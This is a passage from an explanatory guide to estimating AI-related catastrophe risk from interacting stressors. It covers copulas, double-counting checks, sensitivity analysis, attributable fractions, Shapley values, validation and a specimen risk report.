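where p1, p2 and so on are the separate probabilities. With four stress indices at their 1-in-100 levels and θ = 2, the result is 2%, compared with 3.9% under independence. The four indices behave like two independent ones. The chance that all four pass their levels is about 0.44%, whereas independence would make it one in a hundred million. A single parameter produced both figures, and it is hard to believe that conflict and energy shortages have the same link as labour shocks and institutional failure.

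A vine copula lets each pair have its own family and its own strength. It builds the joint distribution from two-variable copulas arranged in layers. For labour stress (1), institutional stress (2) and conflict (3), one possible vine is

joint density = f1 × f2 × f3 × c12 × c23 × c13|2

The f terms are the densities of the separate distributions, and the c terms are the copula densities. The first layer links labour to institutions and institutions to conflict. The second, c13|2, covers any link that remains between labour and conflict once we know the state of institutions. Four variables need six copulas, one for each pair, with three in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third.

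Forecasters can easily double count when they set the conditional links. Suppose all three copulas are Gaussian, and both links in the first layer have a correlation of 0.5. Even if c13|2 has a correlation of zero, labour and conflict have a correlation of 0.25, because both are linked to institutions. A forecaster who believes their overall correlation is 0.25 and enters that value for the conditional link gets an overall correlation of 0.44.

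Five variables need 10 of these copulas and ten variables need 45, each with a family and at least one parameter. Analysts often keep only the first layer or two, which for ten variables means 9 or 17 copulas, and assume independence in the later layers. They also usually assume that a conditional link has the same strength whatever the value of the variable it depends on. That assumption is doubtful for AI stressors, since mass unemployment may be much more likely to lead to war where institutions have already collapsed.

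### Heat and dry air in Brasília

Weather researchers have enough data to choose a copula by how well it fits the records. In *Joint return levels of maximum temperature and minimum relative humidity*, Albernaz, Otiniano and colleagues (2026) studied daily readings from Brasília for 2015 to 2024. They split the readings into 64-day blocks and took the highest temperature and lowest humidity from each. They compared 28 models of the dependence between the two, including independence, using the AIC, a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better.

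A rotated Tawn copula, an asymmetric relative of the Gumbel, scored best at −47.0, compared with −27.5 for the Gaussian. Under the Tawn copula, a block has both a temperature above 36.5°C and humidity below 11.4% about once in ten years.

The evidence against the Gaussian copula is strong, but the case for Tawn over the other asymmetric families is weaker. Ten years of data contain only 57 blocks. The scores also penalize every model for one parameter, although this Tawn copula has two. Penalizing it for both would raise its score to −45.0, still better than the −43.3 of its nearest rivals. Under BIC, which penalizes parameters more heavily, a rotated Joe copula with one parameter would score slightly better than Tawn.

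The hottest and driest days in a block don't have to be the same day, either. *Estimating Concurrent Climate Extremes* (Huang, Monahan and Zwiers, 2021) reports that at one place on the Pacific Northwest coast, the year's heaviest rain and strongest wind fell on the same day in only 9 of 100 simulated years. The same problem affects indices that record the worst labour stress and the worst institutional stress of a decade, since the two may be years apart.

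Huang and colleagues avoid a full joint model by first estimating how extreme one variable gets, and then estimating the distribution of the other on days when the first is extreme. The results can change depending on which variable comes first. The approach suits a forecaster who mainly wants to know what institutions would look like after a severe labour shock.

### Copulas and AI risk

Few analyses of AI risk use copulas, and most that do are illustrative. Murray and colleagues left copulas out of their cyberattack models for simplicity. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) applies a Gaussian copula to an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. The simulation compares the business without AI, with AI in the warehouse only, and with AI at every stage.

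| | No AI | AI in the warehouse | AI at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total | 13.0 | 10.9 | 11.8 |
| Chance that the total exceeds 30 | 17% | 11% | 5% |
| Average of the worst 5% of totals | 50.5 | 44.8 | 63.1 |

In Perrier's model, using AI at every stage makes bad days rarer but the worst days worse. This is not evidence about AI, because Perrier gave the AI versions a small chance of extreme failure. The pattern is still plausible, and the comparison is a good template for a company with real data. The total is hard to interpret because it adds a percentage error in the forecast to times for picking and delivery. A Gaussian copula is also an odd choice for studying catastrophic failures, since it makes the most extreme failures at different stages nearly independent.

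*Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance methods to AI software, points out that there are no loss records from AI catastrophes from which to estimate tail dependence. It suggests using cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers and faulty model releases instead. These could be good analogues for one AI model failing at thousands of companies at once, but they are much poorer ones for unemployment and the rule of law. There, a forecaster has little choice but to ask experts about the extremes and try several copula families.

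### Copula or causal network

A copula can't show what a policy would change. In the earlier comparison of two networks, preventing every labour shock lowered the chance of institutional failure to 28.5% if job losses caused the whole link, but left it at 30% if fast AI progress caused both the labour shock and the institutional failure. The copula is the same in both cases, so the forecaster can't use it to choose between the two figures.

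She could keep the copula and replace the distribution of job losses with a milder one. But this would leave the distribution of institutional stress unchanged, so the model would return 30% even if labour shocks do harm institutions, because the calculation assumes they don't. The policy might also change the copula itself, for instance if the cost of preventing layoffs weakened the government.

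The choice of tool therefore depends mainly on the question. For a few yes-or-no events, conditional probabilities are enough. If the forecaster needs to know what an intervention would do, or how news about one stressor should change her view of its causes, she needs a causal network, even a crude one. A copula is better when the stressors vary by degree, the thresholds may move, nobody can name the causes with confidence, and she only needs to know how often bad outcomes coincide. She should then run at least one copula family with upper tail dependence and one without, and report both answers if they differ.

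A network can also be combined with a copula. The network includes AI progress as a common driver, and the copula models the dependence that remains among the stressors at each speed of progress. The analyst has to estimate the copula within each speed, because one fitted to all futures together would already include the effect of AI progress, and the model would count that effect twice.

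## Checking, dividing up and reporting the estimate

A finished model gives one total, such as the 7.0% chance of serious harm from the noisy-OR model with independent stressors. Before publishing the total, the forecaster should check for double counting and find out which inputs affect it most. Readers will also want to know how much of the risk comes from each cause, which is harder to work out than it seems.

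### Tests for double counting

| Test | Sign of failure | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Add up parts that can't overlap and compare them with a separate estimate of the total | The parts come to more than the total | Separate routes to serious harm add up to 9%, but the direct estimate is 7% |
| List the sources behind every input | One source appears twice | One business survey supports both the 20% for a labour shock and the 40% for fast AI progress |
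| Ask which routes each effect already includes | An indirect effect counts as direct | Conflict's 20% chance of causing harm includes deaths from a collapsed government, and the model adds those deaths again through institutional failure |
| Compare each joint probability with its marginals | The joint probability is higher than one of them | Conflict and an energy shortage together get 12%, but conflict alone gets 10% |
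| Ask what the marginals include before applying an interaction multiplier | They already allow for the interaction | The forecaster raises institutional failure to 36% because of labour shocks, then multiplies by 1.2 for the same link |

Only the joint probability test proves an error by itself. If the parts add up to more than the total, the cause may be the unpacking effect rather than double counting. Two estimates may legitimately share a source if it informs a different quantity in each, but an error in that source will then affect both, so the range around the total should be wider.

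If the parts can overlap, the forecaster has to remove the overlap before comparing them with the total. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit flaws in a computer, shows how much this can matter. If fifteen flaws are independent and each has a 2% chance of being exploited, there is a 26% chance that attackers exploit at least one. If all fifteen are in the same software component, the paper treats them as a single 2% risk and calls the 26% a thirteenfold overestimate. The 2% figure is right only if attackers who exploit one flaw always exploit them all. With weaker positive dependence, the chance is between 2% and 26%.

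Health researchers often have to deal with indirect effects. In the Global Burden of Disease study, *Global, regional, and national comparative risk assessment* counts all the heart disease due to high body-mass index, including the part that works through other risk factors. Combining that figure with the figures for those other factors would count some of the disease twice. Plass, Hilderink and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating risk factor attributable burden*, describe a correction that uses a mediation factor, the share of one risk's effect that passes through another:

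combined share = 1 − (1 − first share × (1 − mediation factor)) × (1 − second share)

The study assumes that low milk intake does harm only through low calcium, so the mediation factor is 1. If low milk intake accounted for 10% of a disease and low calcium for 15% (invented figures), the combined share would be 15%, compared with 23.5% without the correction for mediation.

A further check can reveal interactions that the marginals already include. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) proves that the earlier rule about positive dependence always holds when events are "associated", meaning positively dependent in a strong sense. So if a forecaster adds a common driver that makes every stressor more likely, and the chance of at least one stressor rises, she has probably raised the marginals by mistake.

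For example, suppose she adds the earlier 1% chance of a disaster that causes all four stressors, but uses the old marginals as the stressors' probabilities in every other future. The chance of at least one stressor then rises from 62.2% to 62.6%, whereas it fell to 61.0% when the overall marginals stayed the same.

### Measuring inconsistency

The linear program described earlier can detect contradictory judgements, and a similar one can measure how serious the contradictions are. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) treat each stated probability as the price of a bet that pays $1 if the event happens. They calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, which is zero if the probabilities are consistent.

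In one example, a language model gave a 40% chance that a share price would fall slightly, a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, and an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The two parts add up to only 78.33%. By betting on both parts and against the whole, a bettor could guarantee a profit of 1.1 cents per dollar.

The same calculation works for the stressors. Suppose an expert gives a labour shock a 20% chance, a labour shock with institutional failure 7.2%, and a labour shock without it 14%. The last two should add up to the first, but they exceed it by 1.2 percentage points. The guaranteed profit is a third of that, or 0.4 cents per dollar. Changing each answer by 0.4 points is also the smallest adjustment that makes them consistent, giving 6.8% + 13.6% = 20.4%.

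Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 language models and found guaranteed profits ranging from 0.2 to 20 cents per dollar. The models' answers were less consistent when questions asked about two shares jointly, which suggests that models may be poor at estimating joint probabilities. Training may help, since *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model to forecast cut its violations by 75% on questions about two events both happening, although it became less consistent about events and their opposites. Among Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, but even a perfectly consistent model can be wrong.

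### Which inputs move the total

Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs to see how much the result changes. The table starts from the noisy-OR model with independent stressors and makes one change at a time.

| Change | Chance of serious harm |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| Add fast AI progress as a common driver | 6.9% |
| Double an energy shortage's chance of causing harm, from 3% to 6% | 7.7% |
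| Double a labour shock's, from 5% to 10% | 7.9% |
| Double the leak (harm from all other causes), from 1% to 2% | 7.9% |
| Double conflict's, from 20% to 40% | 8.9% |
| Double institutional failure's, from 8% to 16% | 9.2% |

Doubling the chance that conflict causes harm changes the total about seventy times as much as adding the common driver does. If this model is roughly right, the forecaster would improve the estimate more by finding out how often wars kill 1% of a country's population than by further refining the correlations.

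Institutional failure has a slightly larger effect than conflict in the table, but doubling is an arbitrary test. A better test is to vary each input over the range that experts consider plausible. If they put institutional failure's chance of causing harm between 6% and 10%, the total varies only from 6.4% to 7.5%. If they put conflict's chance of causing harm between 10% and 40%, the total varies from 6.0% to 8.9%, so conflict deserves more attention.

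Changing one input at a time also misses errors that the inputs share. An expert who is too pessimistic about war is probably too pessimistic about failed courts as well. Halving the leak and all four harm probabilities together gives a total of 3.5%, and doubling them gives 13.5%.

The common driver can matter more than conflict when harm requires several stressors at once. If harm requires at least three stressors, doubling the probability of conflict from 10% to 20% raises the risk to 4.3%, while doubling the probability of the driver raises it to 4.5%. If harm requires all four, the risk rises to 0.30% for conflict and 0.39% for the driver.

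Safety barriers follow the same pattern as the nuclear generators described earlier. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the common cause from the barriers' own failures:

P(both fail) = common cause + (1 − common cause) × first barrier × second barrier

The last two terms are the barriers' failure probabilities when the common cause is absent, so the formula doesn't count the common cause twice. Suppose each of these probabilities is 1% and the probability of the common cause is 0.1%. The chance that both barriers fail is then about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be without the common cause. Halving one barrier's failure probability lowers that chance only to about 0.105%, but halving the probability of the common cause lowers it to about 0.06%.

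The forecaster therefore can't know whether dependence between the stressors is worth studying until she decides whether they do harm separately or only in combination.

### Shares that add up to 200%

The attributable fraction is the usual measure of how much of a risk is due to one cause:

attributable fraction = (risk now − risk without the cause) / risk now

Suppose, in a simpler version of the running example, that serious harm occurs if and only if conflict and institutional failure both happen. If the two are independent, the risk is 10% × 30%, or 3%. Preventing every conflict would reduce the risk to zero, and so would preventing every institutional failure. So each cause has an attributable fraction of 100%, and the two fractions add up to 200%.

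This is fine as long as nobody treats the fractions as shares that must add up to 100%. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of chickens that develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in only one of them and concludes that the cause is genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and feeds some of the birds white corn, concludes that the cause is diet. Each cause accounts for 100% of the yellow legs, so the two fractions add up to 200%.

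For heart disease in the European Union in 2019, Plass and colleagues list fractions that add up to 269%, including 56% each for diet and high blood pressure. Even experts find totals above 100% awkward. *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health* (Krieger, 2017) describes how Richard Doll and Richard Peto published a famous table in 1981 in which the causes of cancer added up to 97%. Many readers took the figures as shares of a whole. Peto's 1985 version had almost the same figures but gave the total as "200 or more", because further causes would come to light and many cancers have more than one cause.

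The same problem arises when one cause works through another. In the network with fast AI progress as a common driver, the chance of serious harm is 6.9% overall and 4.8% if progress is slower, so fast progress has an attributable fraction of about 30%. Adding that to the fractions for the four stressors would count the same harm twice, because in this model fast progress does harm only through the stressors.

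### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the risk among its causes so that the shares add up to the total. The forecaster removes the causes one at a time, notes how much the risk falls at each step, repeats this for every possible order and averages the results for each cause.

| Order of removal | Credited to conflict | Credited to institutional failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict first | 3 points | 0 points |
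| Institutional failure first | 0 points | 3 points |
| Average | 1.5 points (50%) | 1.5 points (50%) |

*Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses real data to divide responsibility for lung cancer between smoking and asbestos. In these data, the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% for people exposed to neither, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. Among people exposed to both, the attributable fractions are 85% for smoking and 79% for asbestos. The paper's simplest rule assigns 51.8% of the responsibility to smoking, 45.6% to asbestos and 2.7% to other causes. The shares for smoking and asbestos equal their Shapley values.

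But that rule is a choice. Another of their rules, which gives more weight to a person's existing vulnerability, lowers asbestos's share to 30%. A rule that treats exposure at work as more blameworthy raises it to about 57%. All three rules use the same data, so the shares differ only because of views about fairness.

In the conflict example, the most useful fact for a policymaker is that preventing either cause would prevent all the harm, but the Shapley values don't show this. They would still be 50% each if a country already faced both stressors and either alone were enough to cause the harm, even though removing only one would then prevent none of it. The attributable fractions distinguish the two cases, since they are 100% each in the first and zero in the second.

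Neither measure shows what a realistic policy would achieve. If harm requires both stressors, diplomacy that halves the chance of conflict cuts the risk from 3% to 1.5%, while a court reform that lowers the chance of institutional failure from 30% to 27% cuts it only to 2.7%. The better choice also depends on what each policy costs. Plass and colleagues similarly distinguish attributing disease to risk factors, which compares the world with a hypothetical ideal, from assessing a proposed policy's effects. For a government that plans to tackle the causes in a fixed order, *Estimating and displaying population attributable fractions using the R package* describes sequential fractions, which give the further reduction in risk from each step once the earlier ones are complete.

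Readers may also ask how much of a combined risk is due to AI. In a similar study of climate risks, *Attributing Compound Events to Anthropogenic Climate Change*, Zscheischler and Lehner (2022) found that climate change's share of the risk of a two-part event can be larger or smaller than its share for one part alone, depending on the trends in both parts and the dependence between them. Suppose AI raises the chance of a labour shock from 10% to 20% and the chance of institutional failure from 25% to 30%. AI then accounts for half the risk of a labour shock. If the two stressors are independent, the chance of both rises from 2.5% to 6%, and AI accounts for 58% of it. If they coincide as often as their individual probabilities allow, the chance of both rises from 10% to 20%, and AI accounts for half of it.

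### Validation without catastrophes

Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against records of past events the way insurers can check a flood model. Jackson and colleagues note in their September 2026 workshop paper that people build these models partly to prevent the events that would test them. They recommend testing parts of a model instead.

Forecasts of single stressors are the easiest parts of the estimate to test. They can be graded with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if a labour shock happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. One decade in one country would show very little about accuracy, so the forecaster should also make yearly forecasts for many countries, using lower thresholds that are crossed more often.

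Forecasts about pairs of stressors are much harder to score. Suppose the true chance of institutional failure after a labour shock is 36%, and two forecasters say 36% and 30%. The expected gap between their total scores would reach twice its standard deviation only after about 1,000 independent labour shocks. Milder events could provide more data, but a link between small falls in employment and small declines in the courts may not hold for severe ones.

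Back-testing on past crises gives quicker results. A forecaster could use only data from before 2007, estimate the chance of each stressor in fifty countries over the next decade, and compare the estimates with what happened. The main danger is hindsight, because someone who knows about the 2008 financial crisis may choose variables that predict it. The same problem arises with language models whose training data covers the crisis. Andrews and Sarkar used share prices from after their main model's release to reduce this risk. Workshop participants also warned that sources often disagree about how much damage past events did. As AI spreads, recent cases without AI will become harder to find for comparison.

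Experiments can test individual links in a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the model's assumptions with the results of trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers. They also mention checking whether the ranking of causes by Shapley value stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking is reassuring about the model's structure, but all the experts could still be wrong.

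### Comparing and averaging models

The workshop paper favours using several models, partly because different questions may need different models. For example, one model may be better for deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold, and another for choosing the best way to reduce it. Agreement between models with different assumptions should raise confidence, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. Weather forecasters already average their models, giving more weight to those with better records, and this has made their probabilities more accurate.

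Jackson and colleagues add that models may differ on the size of a risk but match on which intervention would reduce it most, and that this match may be more useful than an accurate total. The running example shows that models can also match on the size of a risk but differ on the best intervention. The table compares the noisy-OR model with the earlier one, in which the chance of harm depends only on how many stressors occur. The stressors are independent in both.

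| | Each stressor can cause harm separately | Harm depends on the number of stressors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Reduction from preventing institutional failure | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Reduction from preventing conflict | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| Reduction from preventing labour shocks | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Reduction from preventing energy shortages | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |

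The totals are close, and their average is 6.4%. Institutional failure ranks first in both models, but the order of the other three differs. Conflict ranks last in the second model because it is the rarest stressor and the model treats a war as no more harmful than a power shortage. That assumption is hard to believe, so a government should prefer the first model's ranking to an average of the two.

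The closeness of the totals is also only weak evidence that either is right, because both models use the same four marginals. Treating the totals as independent confirmation of each other would double count those marginals. Averaging can't fix omissions either. Workshop participants thought many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk because they cover a small part of the possible scenarios, and an average of lower bounds is still a lower bound. Weather forecasters can weight models by their past accuracy, but no model has a record of predicting AI catastrophes, so the weights would be a matter of judgement.

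### A specimen report

A good report shows readers what the estimate covers and how it could be wrong, and doesn't state the figure too precisely. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord asking readers to treat his figures as showing the right order of magnitude. The forecaster should also record the evidence for each assumption, so she knows which to revisit when something changes. Workshop participants generally preferred updating estimates in response to new evidence to updating them only on fixed dates.

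The specimen below uses the network with fast AI progress as a common driver. All its figures are illustrative.

> The chance of serious harm in this country from 2027 to 2036 is about 7%, with a plausible range of 3.5% to 13.5%. Serious harm means that, over some two-year period, deaths exceed the expected number by at least 1% of the population. The figure covers harm from all causes, including harm that would occur without AI. It assumes a 20% chance of a labour shock, 10% of conflict, 25% of an energy shortage and 30% of institutional failure, each as defined in the attached table. The range comes from halving and doubling our estimates of how likely each cause is to produce serious harm, and doesn't allow for errors in the probabilities of the four stressors themselves. We assume that fast AI progress makes all four stressors more likely and that each can cause harm separately. Our alternative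 model, in which they do more harm in combination, gives 6.2%. The 1% we allow for all other causes, such as pandemics, is a guess. We leave out feedback between stressors and the possibility that power shortages slow automation. The estimate would rise to about 9% if conflict were twice as likely to cause serious harm as we assume. We will revise it if employment among people aged 25 to 54 falls by 3 percentage points within a year, if a military crisis begins with a neighbouring state, or if new evidence shows that labour shocks damage the courts.
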